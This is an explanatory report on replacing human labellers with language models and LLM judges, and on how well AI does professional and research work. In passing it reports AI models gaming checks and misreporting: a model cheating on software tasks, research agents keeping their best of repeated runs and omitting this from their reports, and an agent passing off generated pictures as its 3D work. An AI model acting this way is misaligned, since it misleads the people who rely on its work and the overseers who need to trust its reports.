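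Comparing workers' answers doesn't solve the problem of chatbot use, because two workers who ask the same chatbot will agree. Peer prediction scores workers by how well their answers predict other workers' answers. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) extends it to measure only the information that a language model couldn't have supplied. The method detects low-effort copying, but can't yet reliably distinguish it from sensible use of a chatbot.

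### Replacing the crowd on closed tasks

A requester who would be satisfied with a chatbot's labels can get them more cheaply by asking the chatbot directly. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) made the best-known early comparison in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*. They used 6,183 tweets and news articles, mostly about how social media companies moderate content. The tasks were to decide whether a text was relevant, which of six topics it covered, what position it took on an American internet law, and how it framed the issue. ChatGPT and Mechanical Turk workers received the same instructions the researchers had written for trained political science students.

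On average, ChatGPT's labels matched the students' about 25 percentage points more often than the crowd workers' did. Each ChatGPT label cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of the price of a crowd worker's. At those prices, 60,000 labels would cost about $180 from ChatGPT and $5,400 from crowd workers.

The researchers measured accuracy only on texts that two students had labelled the same way. The students agreed about 79 per cent of the time, so this left out many of the most doubtful cases and made the comparison easier. Performance also varied, and on one set of tweets ChatGPT judged relevance correctly only 59 per cent of the time, partly because the instructions gave no examples of tweets about particular users' suspensions. Two ChatGPT labels for the same text agreed at least 91 per cent of the time, but comparing them is closer to asking one labeller twice than to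 asking two people.

The ChatGPT of early 2023 is now obsolete, and a requester with a closed task would usually try a newer model before hiring a crowd. But a model's mistakes can matter more than its accuracy suggests. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether two parties talk about the economy equally often, and in fact 30 per cent of each party's speeches are about it. A model labels the first party's speeches perfectly, but it misreads a favourite slogan of the second party and wrongly counts a further 5 per cent of that party's speeches as being about the economy. The model is 97.5 per cent accurate overall, yet with 2,000 speeches per party, the researcher will find a false but statistically significant difference between the parties (30 per cent against 35).

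In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labels from language models lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science, then used the 13 million resulting labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models' labels led to the wrong conclusion for about 31 per cent of the hypotheses. Most of these mistakes were failures to detect a real effect. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from about 5 per cent for detecting humour to over 65 per cent for some models classifying political ideology.

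Those models are also older, and better ones made fewer such errors. The more lasting finding is that a few human labels can be more useful than many machine labels. Analyses using only 100 human labels produced false positives about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 30 to 40 per cent for analyses that combined human and machine labels without a statistical correction. But small samples of human labels miss many real effects, so using human labels alone isn't always better.

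The slogan would be a problem for training data too, because a model trained on these labels would learn to misread it.

### Written principles instead of preference labels

For open-ended tasks, language models supply training judgements in two main ways. A developer can write general principles and have a model apply them, or use an LLM judge, which is a language model that scores or compares outputs in place of a person. The methods overlap, since a model that picks whichever answer better fits a principle is also acting as a judge.

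Anthropic introduced the best-known version of the first approach in *Constitutional AI* (2022), where the "constitution" was a short list of principles. Its aim was to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmlessness:

1. The model answers a request that someone has written to provoke a harmful reply.
2. The model sees a principle, chosen at random, and has to criticise its answer and rewrite it. Anthropic trains the model on the rewritten answers.
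3. The retrained model writes two answers to each request, and another model picks the one that better fits a principle.
4. These choices become preference labels for a reward model, which then guides reinforcement learning as in RLHF.

The final reward model was trained on about 183,000 harmlessness comparisons made by a model and 135,000 helpfulness comparisons made by people, so people still supplied a large share of the judgements. Crowd workers rated the resulting assistant as less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels, at a similar level of helpfulness. With too much training, the assistant began adding stock phrases of emotional reassurance to its answers.

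Google's *RLAIF* (2023) compared human and machine feedback more directly, on the task of summarising Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from a model trained on machine preferences to those from the starting model 71 per cent of the time. The figure for a model trained on human preferences was 73 per cent, which wasn't significantly different.

Anthropic's constitution has since become much longer. The January 2026 version describes the behaviour Anthropic wants and explains the reasons for it. The company has its Claude models use it to write training conversations and rank possible answers. A longer document can settle more cases in advance, but Anthropic's staff still have to decide what goes in it.

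### Checking a judge against people

Before using an LLM judge, a developer can have several people label a sample of outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts, then compare how often the judge agrees with a person and how often two people agree. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) made this comparison popular. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85 per cent of pairs of chatbot answers, and the experts agreed with each other on 81 per cent.

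This doesn't show that GPT-4 judged better than the experts. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer the first answer in every pair, and the rest prefer the second. Two people will agree

0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52

or 52 per cent of the time. A judge that always picks the more popular answer will agree with a randomly chosen person 60 per cent of the time. It beats the human figure just by siding with the majority, and would do so even if it had picked the popular answer for a silly reason, such as its length.

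Agreement with human labellers is an even worse measure of a language model judge when the labellers make mistakes. If they prefer a confident but false answer in 20 per cent of pairs, a judge that makes the same mistakes will agree with them every time. A judge that chooses correctly in every pair will agree with them only 80 per cent of the time, so the developer may reject it.

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, propose a test of whether a model can pass as a member of a group of human labellers. They replace each labeller in turn with the model and recalculate the group's agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. If agreement barely changes whichever labeller the model replaces, the model is about as consistent with the group as a person is. The model passed on a set of film ratings but not on a set of political claims from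 the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

This test allows for disagreement because it doesn't require a single right answer. But it becomes easier to pass as people disagree more. In a group of four labellers, each person belongs to three of the six possible pairs, so replacing one with a random number generator would roughly halve the group's agreement. A drop from 0.8 to 0.4 would be obvious, but a drop from 0.1 to 0.05 might look like no change. So on very subjective questions, a developer also needs to know why a judge prefers an answer.

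### Faults that agreement can hide

Some of a judge's faults show up if a developer changes something that shouldn't affect the verdict. The MT-Bench researchers ran several such tests in 2023:

| Fault | Test | Result | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Swap the order of two similar answers | GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude 24% | Ask in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie |
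| Length | Pad a list by rewording its items without adding information | GPT-3.5 and Claude fell for it 91% of the time, GPT-4 9% | Adjust scores for length |
| Favouring its own answers | Compare the judge's verdicts on its own answers with people's | GPT-4's answers won about 10% more often when it was the judge, and Claude's about 25% | Use a judge from a different developer |

The position test used pairs of answers written by the same model, so many were close to a tie. Order would matter less for answers of clearly different quality. The researchers also warned that their data were too limited to show that judges favoured their own answers. Current models are much stronger, but *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) still lists all three faults as known problems.

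A model judge's preference for its own style is probably the hardest of these biases to remove. A developer can easily swap the order of two answers to check for position bias, but needs human labels to find out whether the judge was right to prefer its own answers. Using another company's model as the judge may not help, since many models learned from similar text and may share the preference. If the judge's scores become training rewards, the new model will drift towards the style the judge favours.

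Human labels for checking judges can be expensive, particularly in medicine, so Unell and colleagues looked for a better way to choose which outputs people should label. Suppose a hospital wants to know how closely a judge's scores match doctors' scores, and can afford to have doctors score 50 summaries out of 1,000:

1. The judge and several other language models score all 1,000 summaries.
2. A program calculates how closely the judge agrees with the other models on the full set.
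3. It draws 20 random samples of 50, and keeps the one in which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to that figure.
4. Doctors score only that sample, and the hospital uses their scores to estimate the judge's agreement with doctors.

On average across 15 datasets, the method's estimates were 18.7 per cent closer to the truth than estimates from a random sample. It could match random selection with 32.5 per cent fewer human labels. But the method works only if the models' agreement with each other helps predict their agreement with people. If every model overlooks the same dangerous omission, step 3 won't make the doctors any more likely to see an example. The final estimate also measures only agreement, so it can't show whether the judge matched the doctors by preferring long summaries.

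### Can a model teach a standard it lacks?

Training language models on labels from other language models may seem circular. If a model can't distinguish a good letter of condolence from a bad one, its labels can hardly help train another model to write one, and training the model on its own labels looks even less promising.

The usual reply is that judging whether an answer meets a standard is easier than writing one that does. Constitutional AI depends on this, because a model that wrote a harmful answer can often identify what is wrong with it when given a relevant principle. *RLAIF* provides more direct evidence that training can improve a model's summaries even when the labels come from the same model as it was before that training. The model had some ability to recognise good summaries that it wasn't fully using when it wrote its own.

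In the RubricBench experiment, Gemini usually picked the better answer when it used criteria written by people, but did little better than guessing when it used its own. This supports the reply, because Gemini could apply a standard that it had failed to write. It also supports part of the objection, because Gemini did well only when people had already worked out what mattered. People did better than Gemini with the same criteria, so applying them also took some skill.

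Some standards also require information that the judge doesn't have. Adding "the advice should suit the patient" to a constitution doesn't give the judge information about how much a particular patient minds wearing glasses.

So the circularity objection is too strong as a general claim. A model can teach a standard that it recognises but doesn't reliably meet, or one that somebody has written down in enough detail. It has much less to teach where people can't state the standard and the model hasn't learned it from their writing. It may still label such tasks, and it will appear just as confident in those labels as in its others.

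### The work left to people

In a mixed pipeline, a model produces most of the labels, and people define the task, prepare examples and check some of the results. *Beyond the Click* (Zerhoudi and Granitzer, 2026) describes a pipeline of this kind, which labelled what people were probably thinking as they searched the web, used a programming forum or rated films. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed a label for each action, such as that the person had found what they needed or was giving up. GPT-4o then challenged the label and, in a separate role, made the final decision. The two models produced over 530,000 labels.

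The researchers wrote the definitions, and three PhD students labelled 500 sessions to create a reference set. During the main run, experts decided the 1 per cent of cases where the proposal and the challenge conflicted most strongly.

The models' labels matched the reference labels 92.4 per cent of the time, but the researchers had adjusted the instructions on the same 500 sessions until they reached that figure, so accuracy on new sessions may be lower. Even at 92.4 per cent, about 40,000 of the 530,000 labels would be wrong. Experts who reviewed 1 per cent of the labels would see 5,300 and could correct at most about an eighth of the mistakes. They would also never see a mistake that both models made, because labels are flagged only when the models disagree.

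Even the reference labels were guesses, because nobody had asked the original users what they were thinking. The researchers checked whether the labels helped to predict what users did next, and whether they helped more than the same labels in shuffled order. On the film data, the real labels improved predictions by up to 6.6 per cent over a model without labels, but by only 1.8 per cent over the shuffled ones. On web searches, the real labels made almost no difference. This test is more informative than measuring agreement with three students, but few open-ended tasks have an outcome so easy to predict.

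Choosing the most disputed cases is a reasonable way to correct labels, but those cases are harder than average, so a judge's accuracy on them is a poor measure of its overall accuracy. A developer who wants to correct labels and measure overall accuracy needs a separate sample for each.

People can also review every label the model suggests, but their judgements are then no longer independent of the model's. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowd workers tag the themes in conversations about vaccines and city life. Those who saw a model's suggestions tended to adopt them and felt more confident, but were no faster. In the vaccine conversations, they averaged 66 to 91 seconds per passage, compared with 54 for workers without suggestions, although some of the extra time went on rating the suggestions.

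The model's measured accuracy rose significantly when the researchers used the reviewed labels as the answer key, but only because the workers had moved those labels towards the model's suggestions. People checking a model therefore need to label at least some examples before they see its answers.

Human labellers also need to judge answers without asking another model. OpenAI still employs thousands of contractors through other companies, and some of them rate ChatGPT's answers and look for faults such as sycophancy. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several have lost their jobs for using AI to do this work. Under internal instructions, reviewers may not use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation, or tell a worker why they are suspected of using it. The instructions also ban automatic AI detectors as unreliable, so reviewers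 have to rely on their own judgement of the worker's writing and speed.

Keeping chatbots out doesn't guarantee careful labels either. Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox about sometimes choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

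## How much judgement-heavy work has AI learned to do?

Language models in late 2026 do many professional tasks about as well as people in the field if given a clear brief and all the necessary files. They complete far fewer whole projects to a standard a client would accept, and they did badly in two careful tests of original research.

### Short professional tasks

OpenAI's GDPval tests models on tasks from 44 occupations in nine industries, based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's and say which is better. In OpenAI's updated results, the top model won or tied roughly 74 per cent of these comparisons.

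Counting ties as successes raises the model's score a little. If a fifth of the comparisons were ties, a model as good as the professionals would win 40 per cent and tie 20 per cent, scoring 60 per cent. But a score of 74 per cent still means the model won more often than it lost, unless nearly half the comparisons were ties.

The newest scores compare models with one another instead of with people. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses the GDPval tasks and turns blind comparisons into Elo ratings, which are Bradley–Terry scores in different units. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, though two other models were within ten points, well inside the margin of error. The scale fixes a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600, so the chance that Opus 5.5 beats it is

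1 / (1 + 10^(−(1866 − 1600)/400)) = 0.82

The ratings don't show whether either model would beat a professional.

One GDPval task is to produce a one-page stage plan for a touring band. The request specifies who sings, who needs a loudspeaker, that the drummer's loudspeaker should be at about ten o'clock, and in which direction to number the loudspeakers. Finding this out from five musicians could be a good part of a sound technician's job, and whoever wrote the request had already done it. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on GDPval and two similar benchmarks to go with real usefulness, but they argue that the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that high scores wouldn't mean a model could do the whole job.

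Models also cover most of what an answer needs far more often than they cover all of it. When Patel and colleagues scored answers to 615 questions from business-school cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 88.4 per cent with partial credit but met every criterion on only 49.6 per cent of the questions. Some of those criteria were probably not essential, so the lower figure is a harsh measure. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, the leading model in a September 2026 test on long professional documents, met every expert-written criterion on 33.2 per cent of tasks.

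AI scores on judgement-heavy work have risen steadily. Patel and colleagues found that OpenAI models' scores rose by about 23 percentage points over two years. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on more than 6,000 text-based tasks, and found that AI mostly improves gradually across many tasks at once, with few sudden jumps on particular ones.

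### Whole freelance projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI models on 240 complete projects that freelancers on the marketplace Upwork had been paid to do. The median price was $200, and the median time was 11.5 hours. In one project, a client wants her engagement ring redrawn with a differently cut stone, as a 3D model with realistic pictures in two colours of gold. Three trained evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

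When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In the latest results, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 per cent, Opus 4.8 on 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 on 6.3 per cent. The newsletter Import AI's *Fables writes GPU kernels; AI automation; and analog computation* (2026) gave Fable 5's score as 16.1 per cent in July. Several stronger models have come out since then and would probably do better.

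Some of the rise came from giving the agents more resources. The launch tests allowed at most $30 of computing per project. The new tests raised the limit to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and gave each agent a desktop with over 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise its work. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 had the same setup apart from the budget, so the near doubling between them is better evidence that the models themselves improved.

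Scale Labs reports that evaluators agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, but nearly every project failed, so agreement this high could arise by chance. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5 per cent of projects at random would agree on about 95 per cent of them.

In the early tests, the most common problem was amateurish work, which appeared in 45.6 per cent of failures, followed by incomplete files, at 35.7 per cent. Some agents designed a house that changed from one view to the next. Fable 5's ring is far better than earlier attempts, but the Center for AI Safety still calls it unprofessional because of the crude prongs holding the stone.

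The models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, measured by the time a person had needed. The models still couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art and programming work that would have taken a person hours.

The index excludes projects that involve talking to the client, physical work, or a result that takes a long time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. These exclusions make fair grading possible, but they remove much of what makes work open-ended. For example, a freelancer often learns what the client wants by showing a draft and hearing what is wrong with it.

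### Occupations without a benchmark

Most occupations barely appear in tests like these. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to the US government's list of 923 occupations and 18,797 work tasks. It counted a task as covered if at least five benchmark questions resembled it. The benchmarks covered 924 tasks, or about 5 per cent, and 208 occupations had at least one covered task. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90 per cent of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

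| Job family | Occupations with a covered task |
|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 |
| Business and finance | 33 of 48 |
| Science | 15 of 60 |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 |

Mercor sells the data that would fill these gaps, so it benefits if they look large. It also left out benchmarks that leading models have nearly mastered, question-and-answer tests, and most benchmarks with fewer than 25 public tasks, and it acknowledges that an incomplete list makes coverage look lower. Many of the 923 occupations consist mainly of physical work, which nobody would expect a test of computer agents to cover.

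The uneven coverage within office work is harder to explain. The benchmarks cover lawyers' tasks heavily but include very few tasks done by legal secretaries and court clerks, whose work is about as exposed to AI. So a high score for "legal work" may be very weak evidence of how well AI can do the work of most people in a law firm.

### Passing the test and doing the job

Automatic scoring can make models look better at a job than they are. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, compared automatic scoring with judging the work as a whole, using 18 tasks from large open-source software projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the projects' own tests on 38 per cent of the tasks, but none of it was ready to use as submitted. Common problems were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code, which the automatic tests didn't measure.

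That model is long out of date, but the Center for AI Safety found a similar gap when it built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index. The judge opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers adjusted its strictness until it passed about as many projects by four earlier models as people did, then tried it on two newer models:

| Models | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
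|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge rated the models much too highly, but it still ranked them in nearly the right order, so it could help a developer see which of two models is better.

In one project, for example, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that wasn't based on that model. To catch this, the judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look at the shapes, and agents are still poor at operating such programs. A developer who used the judge's verdicts as training rewards would therefore reward fake pictures.

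Models also sometimes cheat on automatic tests. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setting, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

### Two tests of original research

Research is a useful test of judgement because nobody can specify in advance which ideas are worth pursuing. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new training method. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that people had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

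On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and for the same training time it achieved only 15 per cent. It also seemed to copy existing techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models overstated their results in their reports. They had repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores, although they had written in their reasoning that this would inflate the results. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1 point, the best of ten identical runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true value. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out. A person who delegates research to such a model therefore has to check everything, which reduces the benefit of delegating.

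Newer models whose training data probably described the human method did better. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly recreating that method without attribution, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the full paper in a separate test. The models therefore had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one.

The comparison is demanding because the human method was a published success, and most people given the same task and computing time would probably have failed too. But the experiment shows that an automatic score isn't enough by itself. The agents could measure whether a method worked, but each attempt used scarce computing time, so they had to judge which attempts were worth making.

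In another experiment, experts had to judge even the final result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

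The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed earlier research, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. The researchers stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own, but gave up on them too quickly. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

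AI reviewers had already pointed out many of the faults that led Kirgis and colleagues to reject the two papers. The reviews listed serious faults in long lists alongside trivial ones, and the agents gave both similar weight, adding caveats to their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. The researchers suggest that reviews like these might be good enough to train better research agents. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

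Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, and the scores weren't close to acceptance.

Other researchers have reported more success, using ordinary peer review. Clune (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describes a system whose paper passed the first round of review at a workshop that accepts 70 per cent of submissions. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the team had entered three papers and only one had passed. If each of three papers has a 70 per cent chance, at least one will pass

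1 − 0.3³ = 0.973

or about 97 per cent of the time. So the success shows that the system can write a passable workshop paper, but it's weak evidence of research ability.

Peer review is also an unreliable source of labels. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected in a repeat of the process. A model trained on accept-or-reject decisions would therefore learn from labels that depend heavily on luck, even though experts made the decisions.

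### Faster progress on checkable work

Progress has been much faster where a program can check the answer. Opus 4.5 scored under 10 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in early 2026. By the middle of the year, Fable 5 had scored 88 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

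METR also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) puts this at about 30 seconds in 2022, 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours in early 2026. These are mostly programming tasks with clear criteria for success. On the varied projects in the Remote Labor Index, human completion time didn't predict at all whether models succeeded.

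In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI assistance with research accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. It also cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

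The parts of a job that need judgement can limit how much time AI saves overall. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If half of a researcher's time goes on programming and AI makes that a hundred times faster, the research as a whole gets only about twice as fast. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, use this argument, known as Amdahl's law, to explain why rapid progress on checkable tasks might not speed up research overall by much. People still set AI companies' research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026).

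### Forecasting

Nearly all checkable tasks need less judgement than open-ended ones, and they also have clear answers. Forecasting helps to separate these two differences. Someone who estimates the chance of a ceasefire by March has to weigh unreliable reports, judge people's motives and decide which past cases are relevant, and no program can check that reasoning. But in March everyone will know whether there is a ceasefire, and that outcome can serve as the label without a human labeller.

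AI systems took the top two places in the 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026). The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

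Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. In a direct comparison, the professionals' lead on one question is

100 × log(professionals' probability / AI's probability)

If the AI gave the true outcome a 50 per cent chance, a 20-point lead for the professionals means they gave it about 61 per cent, and a 0.26-point lead means they gave it 50.13 per cent.

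These results fit better with the idea that models are held back by the lack of a reliable signal than with the idea that AI is bad at judgement in general. A developer can score a model on thousands of past questions, as long as the model had no access to the answers, and can check whether a change to the system helped.

But forecasting lacks some of what makes other work open-ended. The question writer defines what counts as a ceasefire, and a probability is much easier to score than a report. Most contest questions resolve within months, so they supply labels far sooner than a 15-year dementia trial. A model that can estimate whether a plan will succeed still has to think of a plan worth proposing. In both research experiments, choosing what to try was a large part of the difficulty.

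The forecasting results also don't show why the AI systems improved. The cause may have been training on past outcomes, better general models, or better news search.

### How much of the progress came from human labels?

Human labels clearly improve some skills, as experiments with Yin and colleagues' chat-trained model and OpenAI's InstructGPT showed. Both changed the training while keeping much else the same, but they used small or old models and mostly measured how people or other models rated the answers.

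Nobody has published a similar comparison for the models that lead the 2026 benchmarks. Developers usually describe their training data only in general terms. For example, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 lists public internet data, data from other companies, and information from users, human trainers and researchers. Differences between GPT-5.6 and an older model reflect changes to all of these at once, as well as to the model's size, its verifiable rewards and the tools it can use.

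Even a perfect experiment might not give one answer. Suppose a developer trained four copies of a model on the same text, then tested them on professional tasks, with these invented results:

| | Without verifiable rewards | With verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Without human labels | 20% | 45% |
| With human labels | 40% | 80% |

The two methods together add 60 points. Human labels add 20 of them if the developer introduces them before verifiable rewards, but 35 if the developer introduces them afterwards. Their share of the gain is therefore either a third or more than half, depending on the order. This could happen if the model learned from the labels to explain its work clearly, and clear explanations add more points once the work is correct.

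The copy "without human labels" would still have learned from human judgement. A model's initial training text contains film reviews, marked essays and arguments about which code is better. People write the tests behind many verifiable rewards and the reference answers behind many rubrics. Language models used as judges have usually learned from people's preferences too. A developer could count the labels it bought, but would find it much harder to remove every human judgement from the other data and see what was left.

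Outsiders would need unusual access to study any of this. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and could still only guess how much of the recent acceleration in its R&D came from AI. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the staff had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Companies probably run small experiments before deciding which labels to buy, but the results would be just as useful to their competitors.
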